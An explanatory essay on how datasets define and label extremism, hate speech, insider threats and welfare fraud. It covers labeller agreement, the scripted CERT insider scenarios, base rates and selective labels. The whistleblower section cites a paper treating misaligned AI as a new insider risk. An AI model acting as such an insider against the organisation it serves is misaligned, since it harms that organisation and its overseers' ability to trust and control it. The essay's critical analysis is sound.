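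Category names can also mislead. Dong and colleagues collected tweets by searching for "far-right" and "far-left" keywords, and labelled 151 of the first set and 188 of the second as extremist. They explain that an extremist post with a far-left keyword may come from someone on the far right attacking the left, and vice versa. The two totals count extremist posts by search term, so they can't be used to compare extremism on the left and right.

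Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, tested three definitions of extremism by having models use them to search 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. One was the British definition, and the other two were by scholars of extremism, J.M. Berger and Alex Schmid. Berger's definition centers on the belief that one's own group can't succeed without hostile action against another. Schmid's lists traits such as fanaticism, intolerance and a preference for violence over persuasion.

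Google's Gemma 4 classified 301 documents as meeting Berger's definition and 195 as meeting the British one, but only 153 as meeting both, fewer than half of the 343 that met at least one. Schmid's definition was closer to the British one: 154 of the 246 documents that met at least one of the two met both. After a second model removed doubtful cases, Nikolaev and Mattheis judged those two definitions almost equivalent in practice, despite their very different wording. Some of the remaining gap comes from the model, which wasn't perfectly consistent.

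Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the documents that both models had accepted, ten for each definition, and judged only ten extremist. Five of these had been accepted under the British definition, three under Schmid's and two under Berger's. But Mattheis looked for known extremist narratives, promotion of extremist figures or extremist conspiracy theories, which amounts to a fourth definition. Six of the 20 documents Mattheis rejected were hate speech without such narratives. Berger's definition counts verbal attacks as hostile acts, so some of those six may have met it. Four more were about local politics outside Europe and North America, and Mattheis couldn't classify them without knowing the context.

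### Twenty definitions of hate speech

Hate speech looks more settled, partly because so many definitions of it exist. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collects 20 definitions: 13 from research, three from platforms, two from official documents, and two written by ChatGPT and Gemini. It breaks them down into 14 elements.

Four of the elements form the base of a definition: a communication, a target, hostile content, and a link between the hostility and a characteristic that the target shares with a group. This link separates hate speech from ordinary abuse. Calling a politician the dumbest in the country is offensive, but it becomes hate speech only if the insult is based on something like the politician's religion. The other ten elements either add detail, such as a list of protected characteristics, or introduce something new, such as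 exceptions, coded language and references to law.

All 20 definitions describe hostile content, and almost all clearly name a target. They part ways over which groups count:

- The European Union's code of conduct with technology companies covers race, colour, religion, descent, and national or ethnic origin, but not gender, disability or sexual orientation.
- YouTube's rule includes those three, and adds veterans, immigration status and the victims of major violent events.
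- A 2021 research definition by Mandl and colleagues includes political opinion and social status, and gives "all poor people are stupid" as an example.
- A 2017 definition by Davidson and colleagues has no list, so hatred of any targeted group would qualify, including bankers or the fans of a football club.

A post saying that everyone who votes for a certain party is subhuman would therefore be hate speech under the two research definitions but not under the EU's code or YouTube's rule. If developers trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, correct applications of the first dataset's definition could be counted as errors.

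Some of the agreement comes from copying. Two of the later dataset papers, from 2018 and 2019, repeat, almost word for word, a definition from a 2000 encyclopedia of the American constitution, so the collection contains fewer than 20 independent definitions. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024), which compared definitions across cultures and fields, also found that fields borrow from one another, though the components of their definitions vary a good deal.

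Sorting the definitions also required judgement. Definitions from 2012 and 2021 both use the words "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", but Melis and colleagues' table lists only the later one as linking the abuse to the characteristic. Melis and colleagues also gave language models different definitions and found that the choice affected accuracy, though the effect varied by model.

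Less contentious categories have the same problem. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) describes two protest datasets, one that counts gatherings of three or more people and another that requires at least 50. A dozen people outside a high school asking a school board member to resign would count as a protest only in the first. Neither dataset is wrong, but they count different things, so adding their totals together would be misleading.

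### How often labellers agree

People who share a definition may still apply it differently. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) measured this for radical content. Its dataset holds about 7,800 posts in English, French and Arabic from social media, Telegram and web forums. A contractor collected the posts through keyword searches and labelled each in two ways.

The first label, *radicalisation level*, has six values: no radicalisation, expressing radical views, using radical propaganda, association with a radical group, dehumanising others, and calling for violent action. The second, *call for action*, has five levels for how strongly a post urges people to act.

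The contractor worked to fixed guidelines, but Riabi and colleagues knew little about how it had applied them. They therefore had two linguists relabel 2,624 of the French posts and 921 of the English ones. They kept the rules loose so that the new labels would reflect the linguists' own views. The table gives kappa for each pair of annotators and for all three together.

| | French, radicalisation | French, call for action | English, radicalisation | English, call for action |
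|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist 1 and linguist 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Linguist 1 and contractor | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Linguist 2 and contractor | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Agreement on the French posts is moderate, and agreement on English calls to action is barely better than chance. These figures compare a contractor who had to follow rules with two linguists who were free to depart from them, so they don't show the best agreement careful people can reach. Agreement may be so much lower in English because both linguists were native French speakers, or because they found the English posts far cruder and more violent than the French ones.

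The levels also overlap. Sharing a radical group's propaganda is an example of "using radical propaganda", but the description of "association with a radical group" mentions it too. Two labellers could therefore understand a post in the same way and still choose different levels.

A classifier's score depends heavily on whose labels count as correct. Riabi and colleagues trained a model on the contractor's French labels for calls to action. It scored 65.7 out of 100 against the contractor's labels, but 52.6 against the majority view of all three labellers. Both tests used the same posts and the same type of model. A supplier could truthfully report only the first figure, but a buyer who shared the linguists' idea of a call to action would get a much worse product than expected.

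Specialists agree more easily on a narrower question. De Kock and colleagues studied slang on two forums, one for white supremacists and one for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. They asked specialists whether seeing someone use a word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the person belonged to the forum's community. In a pilot with 50 words for each forum, kappa was 0.76 and 0.79.

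The narrower question no longer covers danger. Much of the slang concerns harmless subjects, such as going to the gym, and journalists or worried parents may pick it up too. A high kappa here shows that specialists recognise a community's vocabulary, and treating their labels as a list of threats would be a mistake.

### Sorting 839 quotes

Lane and colleagues worked at QinetiQ, a British defence company, and Britain's Defence and Security Accelerator partly funded their work, which carries a 2020–2021 copyright notice. They took 839 quotations by 48 people from Wikiquote. The speakers were Islamist and far-right terrorists and extremists, British and European politicians, and Muslim campaigners against violence. The researchers included the campaigners so that the system wouldn't label a quotation extremist just because it mentioned Islam. Many of the earlier studies would have benefited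 from the same precaution.

Three members of one team then sorted the quotes into "centrist", "extremist" and "terrorist", without discussing them or seeing who had said what. The result was 681 centrist quotes, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist.

The study defines "extremist" in two ways. In its description of the system's design, extremist views are those that "could incite violence". In its labelling instructions, an extremist is someone who vocally opposes fundamental values, including democracy. Unlike the first definition, the second includes a pacifist who rejects elections but may exclude a democrat who urges a crowd to beat up strikebreakers. The study doesn't list the other fundamental values, so each rater had to decide whether they included, say, freedom of religion, private property or equality between the sexes.

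The definitions describe people, but the raters judged sentences. A terrorist can say something ordinary, and 22% of the quotes from people the study classed as terrorists were labeled centrist. Another problem is that "centrist" stands for both moderate views and the general population, so no category fits a socialist or libertarian who wants sweeping change by democratic means.

Lane and colleagues give no figure for how often the raters agreed. It would have been useful, because when most quotes fall into one class, raters can agree on most of them by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

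κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If every rater used the three labels in the same proportions as the final dataset, two raters would agree by chance on about 68% of quotes (0.81² + 0.15² + 0.03²). Two raters who agreed on 84% would then have a kappa of only about 0.5. Even a kappa of 0.9 would show only that three colleagues from one company applied the labels similarly.

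The classifier detected 97% of the 28 terrorist quotes but misjudged about 5% of the other 811, so most of the quotes it flagged as terrorist would have been something else. It may also have learned to recognise subjects instead of attitudes. In a simpler version of the system, the words most typical of the centrist class were about British politics, while those most typical of the terrorist class referred to the twin towers and other targets. Such a system might be more likely to flag a historian of the September 2001 attacks than an extremist who talked about the British parliament.

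Lane and colleagues want to follow a person's statements over time, estimate the person's state of mind, and alert analysts when someone seems to be heading towards terrorism. Riabi and colleagues, who had a larger dataset and measured their disagreements, instead warn against using such predictions to profile people or to prosecute them before they have done anything. They release the full dataset only to researchers who ask for it.

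### Labellers' identity and politics

Hate-speech researchers had learned some years earlier that the choice of labellers matters. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that American labellers were more likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive, and that classifiers trained on their labels did the same. Labellers marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when told which dialect a tweet was probably in.

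*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) compared labellers' beliefs with their ratings. Conservatives, and people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts that way. A team of progressives wouldn't produce neutral labels either, because they would have their own sense of which insults are serious. If labellers all share the same politics, their dataset could have a high kappa and still have a strong political slant.

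Newer work shows how much individual labellers vary but explains less about why. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports on 348 people who labelled English tweets as sexist or not. The share of tweets each person labelled sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93%. That range exaggerates the difference between them, because they worked in groups of six and each group saw different tweets. Within the groups, people sided with the majority 85% of the time on average, but one did so only 43.5% of the time.

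Riabi and colleagues chose their two linguists partly because they differed. One was a practising Muslim of North African background in her late twenties, and the other was a left-leaning European Catholic in her early forties. With only one person of each kind, we can't tell whether a disagreement came from religion, age, politics or personality. On French calls to action, the second linguist agreed more with the contractor, whose background is unknown, than with her colleague. The study shows that labellers differ, but not how much of the difference comes from who they are.

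Riabi and colleagues also tested the classifiers for bias. Real posts seldom reveal much about who wrote them, so the researchers had a language model write posts in the voice of invented people, each with an age, job, ethnicity, religion and so on. The two linguists labelled these posts too. The researchers then measured how much error rates differed between groups, using the *equalised odds difference*. They compared how often the classifier cleared posts from each group, first among posts that should have been cleared and then among posts that shouldn't. Each comparison gives a gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, and 0 means equal treatment.

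For English posts, the gap was 0.68 for ethnicity, 0.66 for nationality, 0.57 for religion, 0.23 for political views and 0.05 for gender. A gap of 0.68 could mean, for example, that the classifier cleared 90% of the harmless posts by one ethnic group and only 22% of those by another.

The figures for real users could be much smaller. Some groups made up only 1% or 2% of the invented people, so a few odd posts could produce a wide gap. The linguists also noticed that the generated posts sometimes relied heavily on stereotyped keywords. The result is a reason for an agency to run the same test on its own data, where it may know more about the people concerned.

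### Carelessness, vague rules and differences of value

A low kappa can have several causes, which call for different remedies. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished *prescriptive* labelling, in which everyone must apply one view, from *descriptive* labelling, in which the aim is to record the range of views people hold. Disagreement in a prescriptive project means that somebody made a mistake or the rule was unclear, but in a descriptive project it may be what the researchers were looking for. Riabi and colleagues' figures are hard to interpret because their contractor labelled prescriptively and their linguists labelled descriptively.

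Carelessness is the easiest cause to test for. A project can slip the same post into a labeller's queue twice, a few weeks apart, and see whether the answer changes. Without such a check, it's hard to tell why the person who sided with the majority on 43.5% of the sexism labels disagreed so often. Someone answering a yes-or-no question at random would agree with the majority about as rarely, but so might a thoughtful person with unusual standards.

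Good labelling is expensive. Riabi and colleagues spent €72,000 on a year's worth of labelling time and provided psychological support because the posts were distressing. A project that pays crowdworkers a few cents per post should expect more guesses from tired workers.

When labellers are consistent with themselves but not with each other, the rule may be vague. Govers and colleagues describe a well-known 2016 dataset by Waseem and Hovy, which used an 11-part test for offensive tweets. One part covers tweets that support "problematic" hashtags, but the test doesn't define "problematic". Uncertainty about what counted as sexism caused 85% of the disagreements between the dataset's labellers. To check whether a rule is vague, researchers can rewrite it with examples and have people label the posts again. If agreement rises, the old wording was at least part of the problem.

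Coders sometimes can't tell whether a post is hateful even when the rule is clear. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), they could mark such a text as "unclassifiable" instead of guessing. This keeps posts from being wrongly labeled hateful because context is missing, provided that whoever trains the classifier doesn't convert the unclassifiable cases into a yes or a no.

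Differences in labellers' values remain after a project has dealt with other sources of disagreement. Suppose one post calls immigrants parasites and another calls landlords parasites. Riabi and colleagues' description of dehumanising content covers ethnicity, religion, nationality and "any identifying characteristic". Two careful labellers can understand both posts and the rule and still disagree about whether owning property is a characteristic that deserves protection. If such disagreements persist under a clear rule and vary with labellers' politics or background, carelessness and vagueness are poor explanations for them.

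The institution can settle the disagreement by adding a sentence about landlords to the rule. Kappa will then rise, but only because someone with authority has chosen one answer. Meta's reviewers could have reached almost perfect agreement on "shaheed" in the same way.

Developers can also train a classifier on each labeller's answers separately and combine the predicted answers by vote. When Riabi and colleagues tried this on the French posts, the score against the contractor's labels fell from 65.7 to 58.3, while the score against the majority label rose from 52.6 to 57.0.

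An agency or platform still has to act on one answer for a disputed post, but keeping every label preserves a record of the disagreement. If the labellers split two to one over a post like the one about landlords, the person hearing an appeal could find out that one of them had thought it acceptable, and why.

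## What insider-threat datasets count as a threat

The best-known insider-threat datasets are synthetic. Their makers invented a workforce, decided which of its members were guilty, and generated everyone's computer records. Nobody had to label the records afterwards, so there were no disagreements between labellers. A detector's score on this data measures how well it finds the crimes the makers had in mind.

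Researchers use data about invented employees because organisations have to monitor their own staff to collect real records, and then have legal and ethical reasons not to share them. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2020) found no comprehensive real-world dataset open to the public, and reported that most recent studies used synthetic data from CERT, a computer-security division at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT defines a malicious insider as someone who intentionally misuses authorised access in a way that harms the organisation's information or systems. Others define the term differently, and *Toward an Ontology for Insider Threat Research* (2013) compared 42 definitions of "insider" and "insider threat".

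### How the CERT data were made

In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) describe how they generated the data for a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their software simulated the logs of every workstation in a large organisation over 500 days. It gave each employee friends, a place in the hierarchy, interests, personality scores and a level of job satisfaction, and let these affect one another. For example, employees became less satisfied if people close to them lost their jobs, and dissatisfied employees became less punctual.

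Counter-intelligence experts advised on the attacks, which the software wrote into the logs in the same format as ordinary work. Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data for the ordinary work, so they chose most of its settings ad hoc. They also struggled to produce realistic text. In one widely used version, the content of an email is just a list of keywords, according to the accompanying *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*.

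Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged that their simulated data can test whether a program finds the 0.1% of staff who use USB drives most often, but not whether those people are more likely to be malicious. In a simulation, they are more likely to be malicious only if the designers made them so. The data can therefore show that a detector works as intended, but can't establish the construct validity of the category it detects.

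A later project made the background data more realistic. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014) blended attacks into the records of real computer users, but they still invented the attacks, scripting them as episodes of a fictional crime series.

### The five scenarios

Yuan and Wu list the five attacks in version 6.2 of the CERT data, each carried out by a different employee. The figures in brackets are their counts of malicious events.

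1. An employee who has never worked late or used removable drives starts doing both, and uploads data to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents (22).
2. An employee browses job websites, asks a competitor for work, and steals data on a thumb drive before leaving (242).
3. A disgruntled system administrator installs a keylogger, which records what someone types, on his supervisor's computer. The next day he logs in as the supervisor, sends a mass email that causes panic, and leaves the organisation (18).
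4. An employee logs into a colleague's computer, searches for interesting files and emails them home (134).
5. An employee whose group has suffered heavy layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox, planning to profit from them (4).

Most employers would want to know about all five. But the scenarios include motives that the logs don't contain. The fifth employee's log records only an upload, and we know about the plan to profit only from the scenario description. The first scenario doesn't specify what the employee leaks or why, so someone exposing a crime could produce the same log entries.

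None of the five employees takes evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector, so testing a detector on these attacks can't show whether it would flag a whistleblower as a thief. None of them causes harm by accident or embezzles either, although Yuan and Wu treat fraud as one of the three main kinds of insider threat.

CERT released ten versions of the data. These are the best-supported figures for the three that recur most often in the studies discussed here:

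| Version | Staff | Insiders | Share of staff | Scenarios | Malicious events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% | 3 | about 7,320 |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 5% | 4 | about 10,300 |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 470 |

Published event counts differ too little to matter. *Insight-LLM* (2025) gives 7,316 for version 4.2 and 10,306 for version 5.2, while *MambaITD* (2025) gives 7,323 and 10,328.

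The disagreements over the number of people are more serious. *Insider Detection using Deep Autoencoder and Variational Autoencoder Neural Networks* (2021) gives 30 insiders in version 4.2, but Yuan and Wu, *Insight-LLM* and *Hybrid Deep Learning Model using SPCAGAN Augmentation for Insider Threat Analysis* (2022) all give 70. For version 6.2, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues refer to 29 insiders in *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025), but Yuan and Wu give only five and identify each by user name. Yuan and Wu's table gives 2,500 staff, but their text gives 5 insiders and 3,995 normal users, which makes 4,000. Their event counts for the five insiders also add up to only 420. The total of 470 is probably right, because Yumlembam and colleagues' training and test sets together contain 470 malicious sequences.

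The choice of version affects how good a detector looks. CERT deliberately gave version 4.2 an amount of malicious activity that it describes in the release notes as "unrealistically high", so that researchers would have enough examples to learn from. Precision measured on that version will therefore be much higher than in a workplace where one employee in a thousand is a thief.

### What a detector learns from a script

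Hall, Pitropakis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Malicious Insider Threat Scenarios Using Organizational Data and a Heterogeneous Stack-Classifier*, trained classifiers to recognise the WikiLeaks scenario in version 4.2. (They state that each of its three scenarios has 30 culprits, but the resulting total of 90 is also too high.) They took one month of records and kept only the 266 employees who had ever used a removable drive. This left 7,260 employee-days, 18 of them malicious. They then discarded most of the innocent days, leaving 270.

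The classifiers received five facts about each employee-day:

- how unusual the employee's logon time was
- how likely the employee was to use a removable drive, if one was used that day
- whether the organisation employed the person that month
- whether it still employed the person the next month
- which of seven personality groups the person belonged to

Nothing in the list records a visit to WikiLeaks. The classifiers could learn that the culprits worked odd hours, used drives and then left, but could not distinguish a leaker from someone who stayed late to finish a project before starting a new job.

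The fourth fact, whether an employee has left by the following month, is also not yet known when an employer is watching the logs. It was an excellent clue because every culprit in the data had left by then, but a detector that relies on it partly measures resignation. In July, an employer may know who has handed in their notice, but not who is about to leave without giving any.

The combined classifier caught 14 of the 18 malicious days and wrongly flagged 8 of the 270 innocent ones. Its accuracy was about 96%, but a program that never flagged anybody would have scored 94%. The result also looks much weaker if we put the discarded days back and assume the same error rates:

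| | Hall and colleagues' sample | All 7,260 employee-days |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious days caught | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Innocent days wrongly flagged | 8 of 270 | about 215 of 7,242 |
| Precision | 64% | about 6% |

Hall and colleagues sensibly trained on one scenario at a time, because a leak and sabotage look different in the logs and a single model for both might be too vague to catch either. Separate models would also show an employer which kind of threat had been flagged. But the employer would need a model for every kind of attack, including those nobody has written a scenario for.

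More recent detectors can be given the script's answers even more directly. Yumlembam and colleagues programmed theirs to record visits to wikileaks.org and dropbox.com, and to count the terms "Jobs", "Key-logging" and "key log". These features match four of the five scenarios. Monitoring uploads to Dropbox is reasonable, but that flag would miss a thief who used another file-sharing site.

Even with these clues, the detector found only 80% of the malicious sequences in its version 6.2 test and wrongly flagged 15% of the normal ones. The test had 74,145 normal sequences, so the detector raised about 11,100 false alarms and 105 correct ones.

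### The official definition and the warning signs

The US government's category is wider than CERT's. A 2011 executive order requires agencies with access to classified information to run insider-threat programmes, and a White House policy of November 2012 defines the threat. As quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*, the policy covers insiders who use their access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security, including through espionage, terrorism or unauthorised disclosure. An official who damages security by attaching the wrong file to an email could meet this definition but not CERT's, which requires intent.

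Agencies want to prevent such harm, so they look for earlier signs. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) requires them to be able to record keystrokes, capture screens and read the full content of emails and chats on classified networks. It also lists personnel records that programmes may find useful, including complaints about lateness, disciplinary statements, mental health records, deductions from pay to cover debts, and equal opportunity complaints, which employees make when they believe they have suffered discrimination. A government training course, the Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Insider Threat Awareness*, asks staff to notice changes in their colleagues' "behavior and attitude". CERT's scenarios include anger at the employer and browsing job websites.

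The detection method uses lateness, anger and keenness to find another job as signs of a threat, on the assumption that they predict harm, though they do not harm national security in themselves. The training course gives some evidence for this assumption. It opens with three real insiders whose co-workers had seen them act suspiciously but mostly had not reported it.

But cases like these start with the culprits and look back. They can show how many culprits had a sign, but not how many people with the sign were culprits. Suppose 80% of data thieves had been looking for another job, as had 20% of all staff, and one employee in a thousand is a thief. The chance that a given job-seeker is a thief is then

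0.8 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.004

or 0.4%. Even a sign that most thieves share would point to an innocent person 249 times out of 250. An employer could estimate these numbers from real records, but not from CERT's data, where the designers decided who looked for work.

The National Insider Threat Task Force recognises some of the danger. It advises agencies to use only data and alerts with a rational connection to insider threats, and notes that personnel records can also clear people, for example when a new position explains unusual activity. It also wants agencies to keep the details of their alerts secret, even from most of their computer staff, who could otherwise evade them. Employees are told that the agency monitors them, but not what will get them flagged, so they depend on lawyers and oversight officials to catch a bad rule.

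### Leakers, spies and whistleblowers

The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive government secrecy, objected in 2013 that the policy put spies, terrorists and leakers in one category. Agencies could therefore use specialists in catching spies and terrorists to investigate people suspected of talking to the press. The federation also thought the policy ignored the option of reducing leaks by keeping fewer secrets. That might discourage officials who leak because the government has withheld information from the public, but it would do little to stop spies.

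Good overall results could hide a failure to catch spies, as with the hypothetical firm that counted both data theft and speaking to reporters as insider threats.

In early 2016, the Federation of American Scientists reported that several whistleblower groups had asked the intelligence agencies' inspector general to investigate whether insider-threat programmes had targeted whistleblowers, and to separate whistleblowing from insider threats. The request shows that the groups feared such misuse, but doesn't establish that it had happened.

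Supporters of the policy can reply that the law already separates lawful disclosures from leaks. Under the 2024 guide, a disclosure is lawful if it goes to someone legally allowed to receive it, such as an inspector general in many cases, and anything else is a leak. Programmes must follow whistleblower protections and consult lawyers and civil liberties officials. The task force reports that many agencies tell staff not to use the programmes for political purposes or for retaliation against whistleblowers.

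Supporters can also argue that the broad category fits the policy's purpose, which is to protect national security. A secret can do as much damage when a newspaper publishes it as when a spy sells it, because hostile governments can read the newspaper. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, list Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, alongside Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who disclosed secrets for publication. People who admire Snowden can still accept that an agency needs to know when someone is copying its files in bulk.

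The legal distinction between a whistleblower and a leaker is fairly easy to apply once a document has been sent, because logs record the recipient. An agency could configure its detector to ignore messages to the inspector general. Before anything is sent, a whistleblower and a leaker may both search for files and copy them, and a detector that monitors copying will flag both. Whether the whistleblower is protected then depends on the people who investigate the flag.

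Those people may also see the employee's discrimination complaint. It could help the employee by explaining why they copied their own performance reviews. But it could also make the employee look resentful, and so more dangerous, for using a procedure the law provides.

### Language models as readers of staff records

Language models can search staff records for threats without training on scripted attacks. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) uses one model to summarise each run of ten events as 17 risk indicators, and a second to decide from a series of these summaries whether an attack is under way. On version 5.2 of the CERT data, its best configuration beat the previous leading language-model system by 11.4 points on F1, which combines precision and recall.

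Alghamdi and colleagues gave their models data on who received an email and what was attached, but not the message itself. To save computing time, they used only the records of the 99 insiders, so the data included no innocent employees. The harmless examples came from the insiders' ordinary activity around the attacks. About 46% of the examples were malicious, and the researchers warn that their precision figures don't reflect the rate in the full data. The test shows that the models can often distinguish an insider's malicious activity from that person's ordinary activity, but it doesn't measure how often they would wrongly flag the other 1,901 employees.

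*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used language models to write its test data, system logs in which 1% of the entries were threats, and then to search for those threats. This avoids spying on real staff, but a detector may do well partly because its criteria for a threat match those of the model that wrote the logs.

Gelman and Hastings (2025), in *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis*, tested models on prose from Glassdoor, a public website where people review their employers anonymously, rather than on internal messages. They asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, to score 385 reviews for "insider threat sentiment" from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). The prompt didn't define an insider threat.

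A specialist scored the same reviews on a scale with five levels, each 0.2 wide. After the researchers corrected some errors in the specialist's scores, the models' scores still differed from the specialist's by 0.25 on average, more than a whole level. On reviews that Claude wrote, the models' scores differed from the intended score by only 0.09.

In one of those invented reviews, an employee complained of burnout and wrote that the company manipulated data to hide problems and forced staff to misrepresent their findings. Claude scored the review 0.15 and GPT-4o scored it 0.10, both in the critical-threat range of the specialist's scale. Claude's explanation was that the employee's distress "could motivate malicious insider actions".

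The prompt is part of the problem because it counts a negative opinion of an employer as a sign of threat. But a clearer prompt based on the specialist's scale wouldn't have solved the problem, since that scale puts "explicit objections to policy or managerial malfeasance" at the second most serious level. A firm that applied the scale to internal email would be looking for much the same people as the food manufacturer with its rule against "disloyalty".

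The models rated another review as less threatening than the specialist did. A software developer who wanted more challenging work wrote that no amount of money was "enough". The specialist gave the review 0.12, a critical threat, while GPT-4o gave it 0.75 and Claude 0.85. The models' scores seem more sensible, since wanting a more interesting job isn't a plan to harm anyone. But Gelman and Hastings used the specialist's scores as their gold standard, so the difference counted against the models.

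## What welfare-fraud systems count as fraud

Welfare agencies have the results of thousands of real investigations, which the makers of insider-threat datasets lack. A benefits office can train a classifier on its own records of whom it investigated and how each case ended, instead of on scripted cases. But these records show what an investigator concluded about a payment, while fraud depends on what the claimant meant to do.

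### From intent to overpayment

In law, fraud generally requires intent to deceive. Suppose two people on benefits each receive €900 too much, one because she hid a weekend job and the other because he reported a pay rise on the wrong form. Only she committed fraud, but both files may end with the same entry, "overpayment found", and a classifier trained on that entry learns to flag both kinds of case. Agencies use such labels because overpayments are easier to record than intent.

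Three Dutch systems, all now out of use, are unusually well documented. DUO, the national student-finance agency, scored students who received the higher grant for living away from their parents. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to screen new welfare applications. Rotterdam scored people already on welfare.

| System | What the institution wanted to find | What its records contained |
|---|---|---|
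| Student-grant profile | Students who didn't live at the address they had given | Whether a check concluded that the student was entitled to the grant |
| Smart Check | Applications with serious errors | Whether staff judged an application "investigation-worthy" |
| Rotterdam's model | Welfare fraud | Past cases that the city had recorded as fraud |

The first two labels don't require intent, and the third is only as good as the city's reasons for calling a past case fraud.

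The Dutch childcare-benefits affair is the best-known example of what can happen when an agency treats errors as fraud. Authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The authorities could demand the whole benefit back over a small paperwork mistake. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

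Failing to separate error from fraud can also benefit people who committed fraud. When the Dutch government announced plans to reverse DUO's decisions against students, the minister acknowledged that students who had deliberately abused the grant would also receive compensation. The City of Amsterdam has promised to distinguish more sharply between deliberate misuse and unwitting mistakes. A classifier could help make that distinction only if someone had recorded it in the training data.

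### How the student-grant profile worked

DUO used a fixed formula from 2012 to 2023, with no machine learning. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, published the full scoring tables. The formula is

risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 depends on the combination of the student's age and distance from their parents' home. It ranges from 120 points for a teenager in the same postcode as their parents to 5 for a student of 25 or older who lives more than 50 kilometres away. R3 adds as many as 30 points for some older students who left home young and have hardly moved since.

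Students who scored 80 or more were in the "very high" category, and those who scored 60 to 79 were in the "high" category. DUO treated both categories as high risk.

Two 20-year-olds who each live 7 kilometres from their parents and differ only in their education both get 65 points from R2 and none from R3.

- Lower vocational student: 1.2 × (65 + 0) = 78, high risk
- University student: 0.8 × (65 + 0) = 52, medium risk

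If both students lived 1.5 kilometres from their parents, the vocational student would score 102 and the other 68. Both would then be high risk, but only the vocational student would be in the top category.

The formula therefore treats the vocational student as 50% riskier than an otherwise identical university student. DUO had little evidence for this. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, traced the criteria to the experience and common sense of staff, and the weights to an analysis of 934 students in 2010. Nobody recorded how DUO had chosen those students, and some formulas are missing from the surviving spreadsheet.

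In a random sample from 2014, 5 of 68 vocational students (7%) and 9 of 319 other students (3%) were found to have used the grant unlawfully. The difference is in the direction DUO had assumed, but the numbers are too small to support four separate weights. The Dutch government (2024) later told parliament that a student's type of education had not been a justified criterion.

After the formula had ranked the students, DUO's staff went through the list and chose whom to check. They could see each student's name and address. They had instructions to look for students registered near their parents, so distance affected both the risk score and the choice of whom to check. In 2014, students in the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a home visit.

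Staff skipped student houses, because checks on 366 residents in Groningen in 2013 had found little misuse and raised practical and legal difficulties. Students who lived with a brother or an aunt counted as a possible risk, although the law entitled them to the grant, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

### Outcomes exist only for the people investigated

An agency learns the outcome only for people it investigates. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Let U = 1 if a student's grant is unlawful, S = 1 if the agency investigates the student, and x be everything the classifier can see. The agency wants P(U = 1 | x), but it can estimate only P(U = 1 | x, S = 1) from its files. The two can differ a great deal if investigators pick cases using information that isn't in x, such as a surname or a crowded address. Counting everyone the agency never investigated as honest is worse,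 because a group will then look more honest the less often the agency checks it.

Most agencies can't measure the gap because they never check people at random. DUO ran random checks in 2014 and 2017, and Algorithm Audit compared the results with those of DUO's ordinary checks.

| Share with unlawful use | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole random sample | 14 of 387 (3.6%) | 11 of 293 (3.8%) |
| Those rated high or very high risk | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 2 of 111 (1.8%) |
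| Everyone else in the sample | 7 of 338 (2.1%) | 9 of 182 (4.9%) |
| Students DUO chose to check | 1,238 of 3,179 (38.9%) | 330 of 934 (35.3%), in 2019 |

In 2014, DUO's own checks found unlawful use at more than ten times the rate of random checks. The random checks found a rate of 3.6%, which implies about 9,000 unlawful grants among the roughly 249,000 students who had the grant. Because the sample was small, the true number could be anywhere from about 5,000 to 15,000. DUO found 1,238 unlawful grants, so even on the lowest estimate it missed most cases, and those cases left no label for a classifier to learn from.

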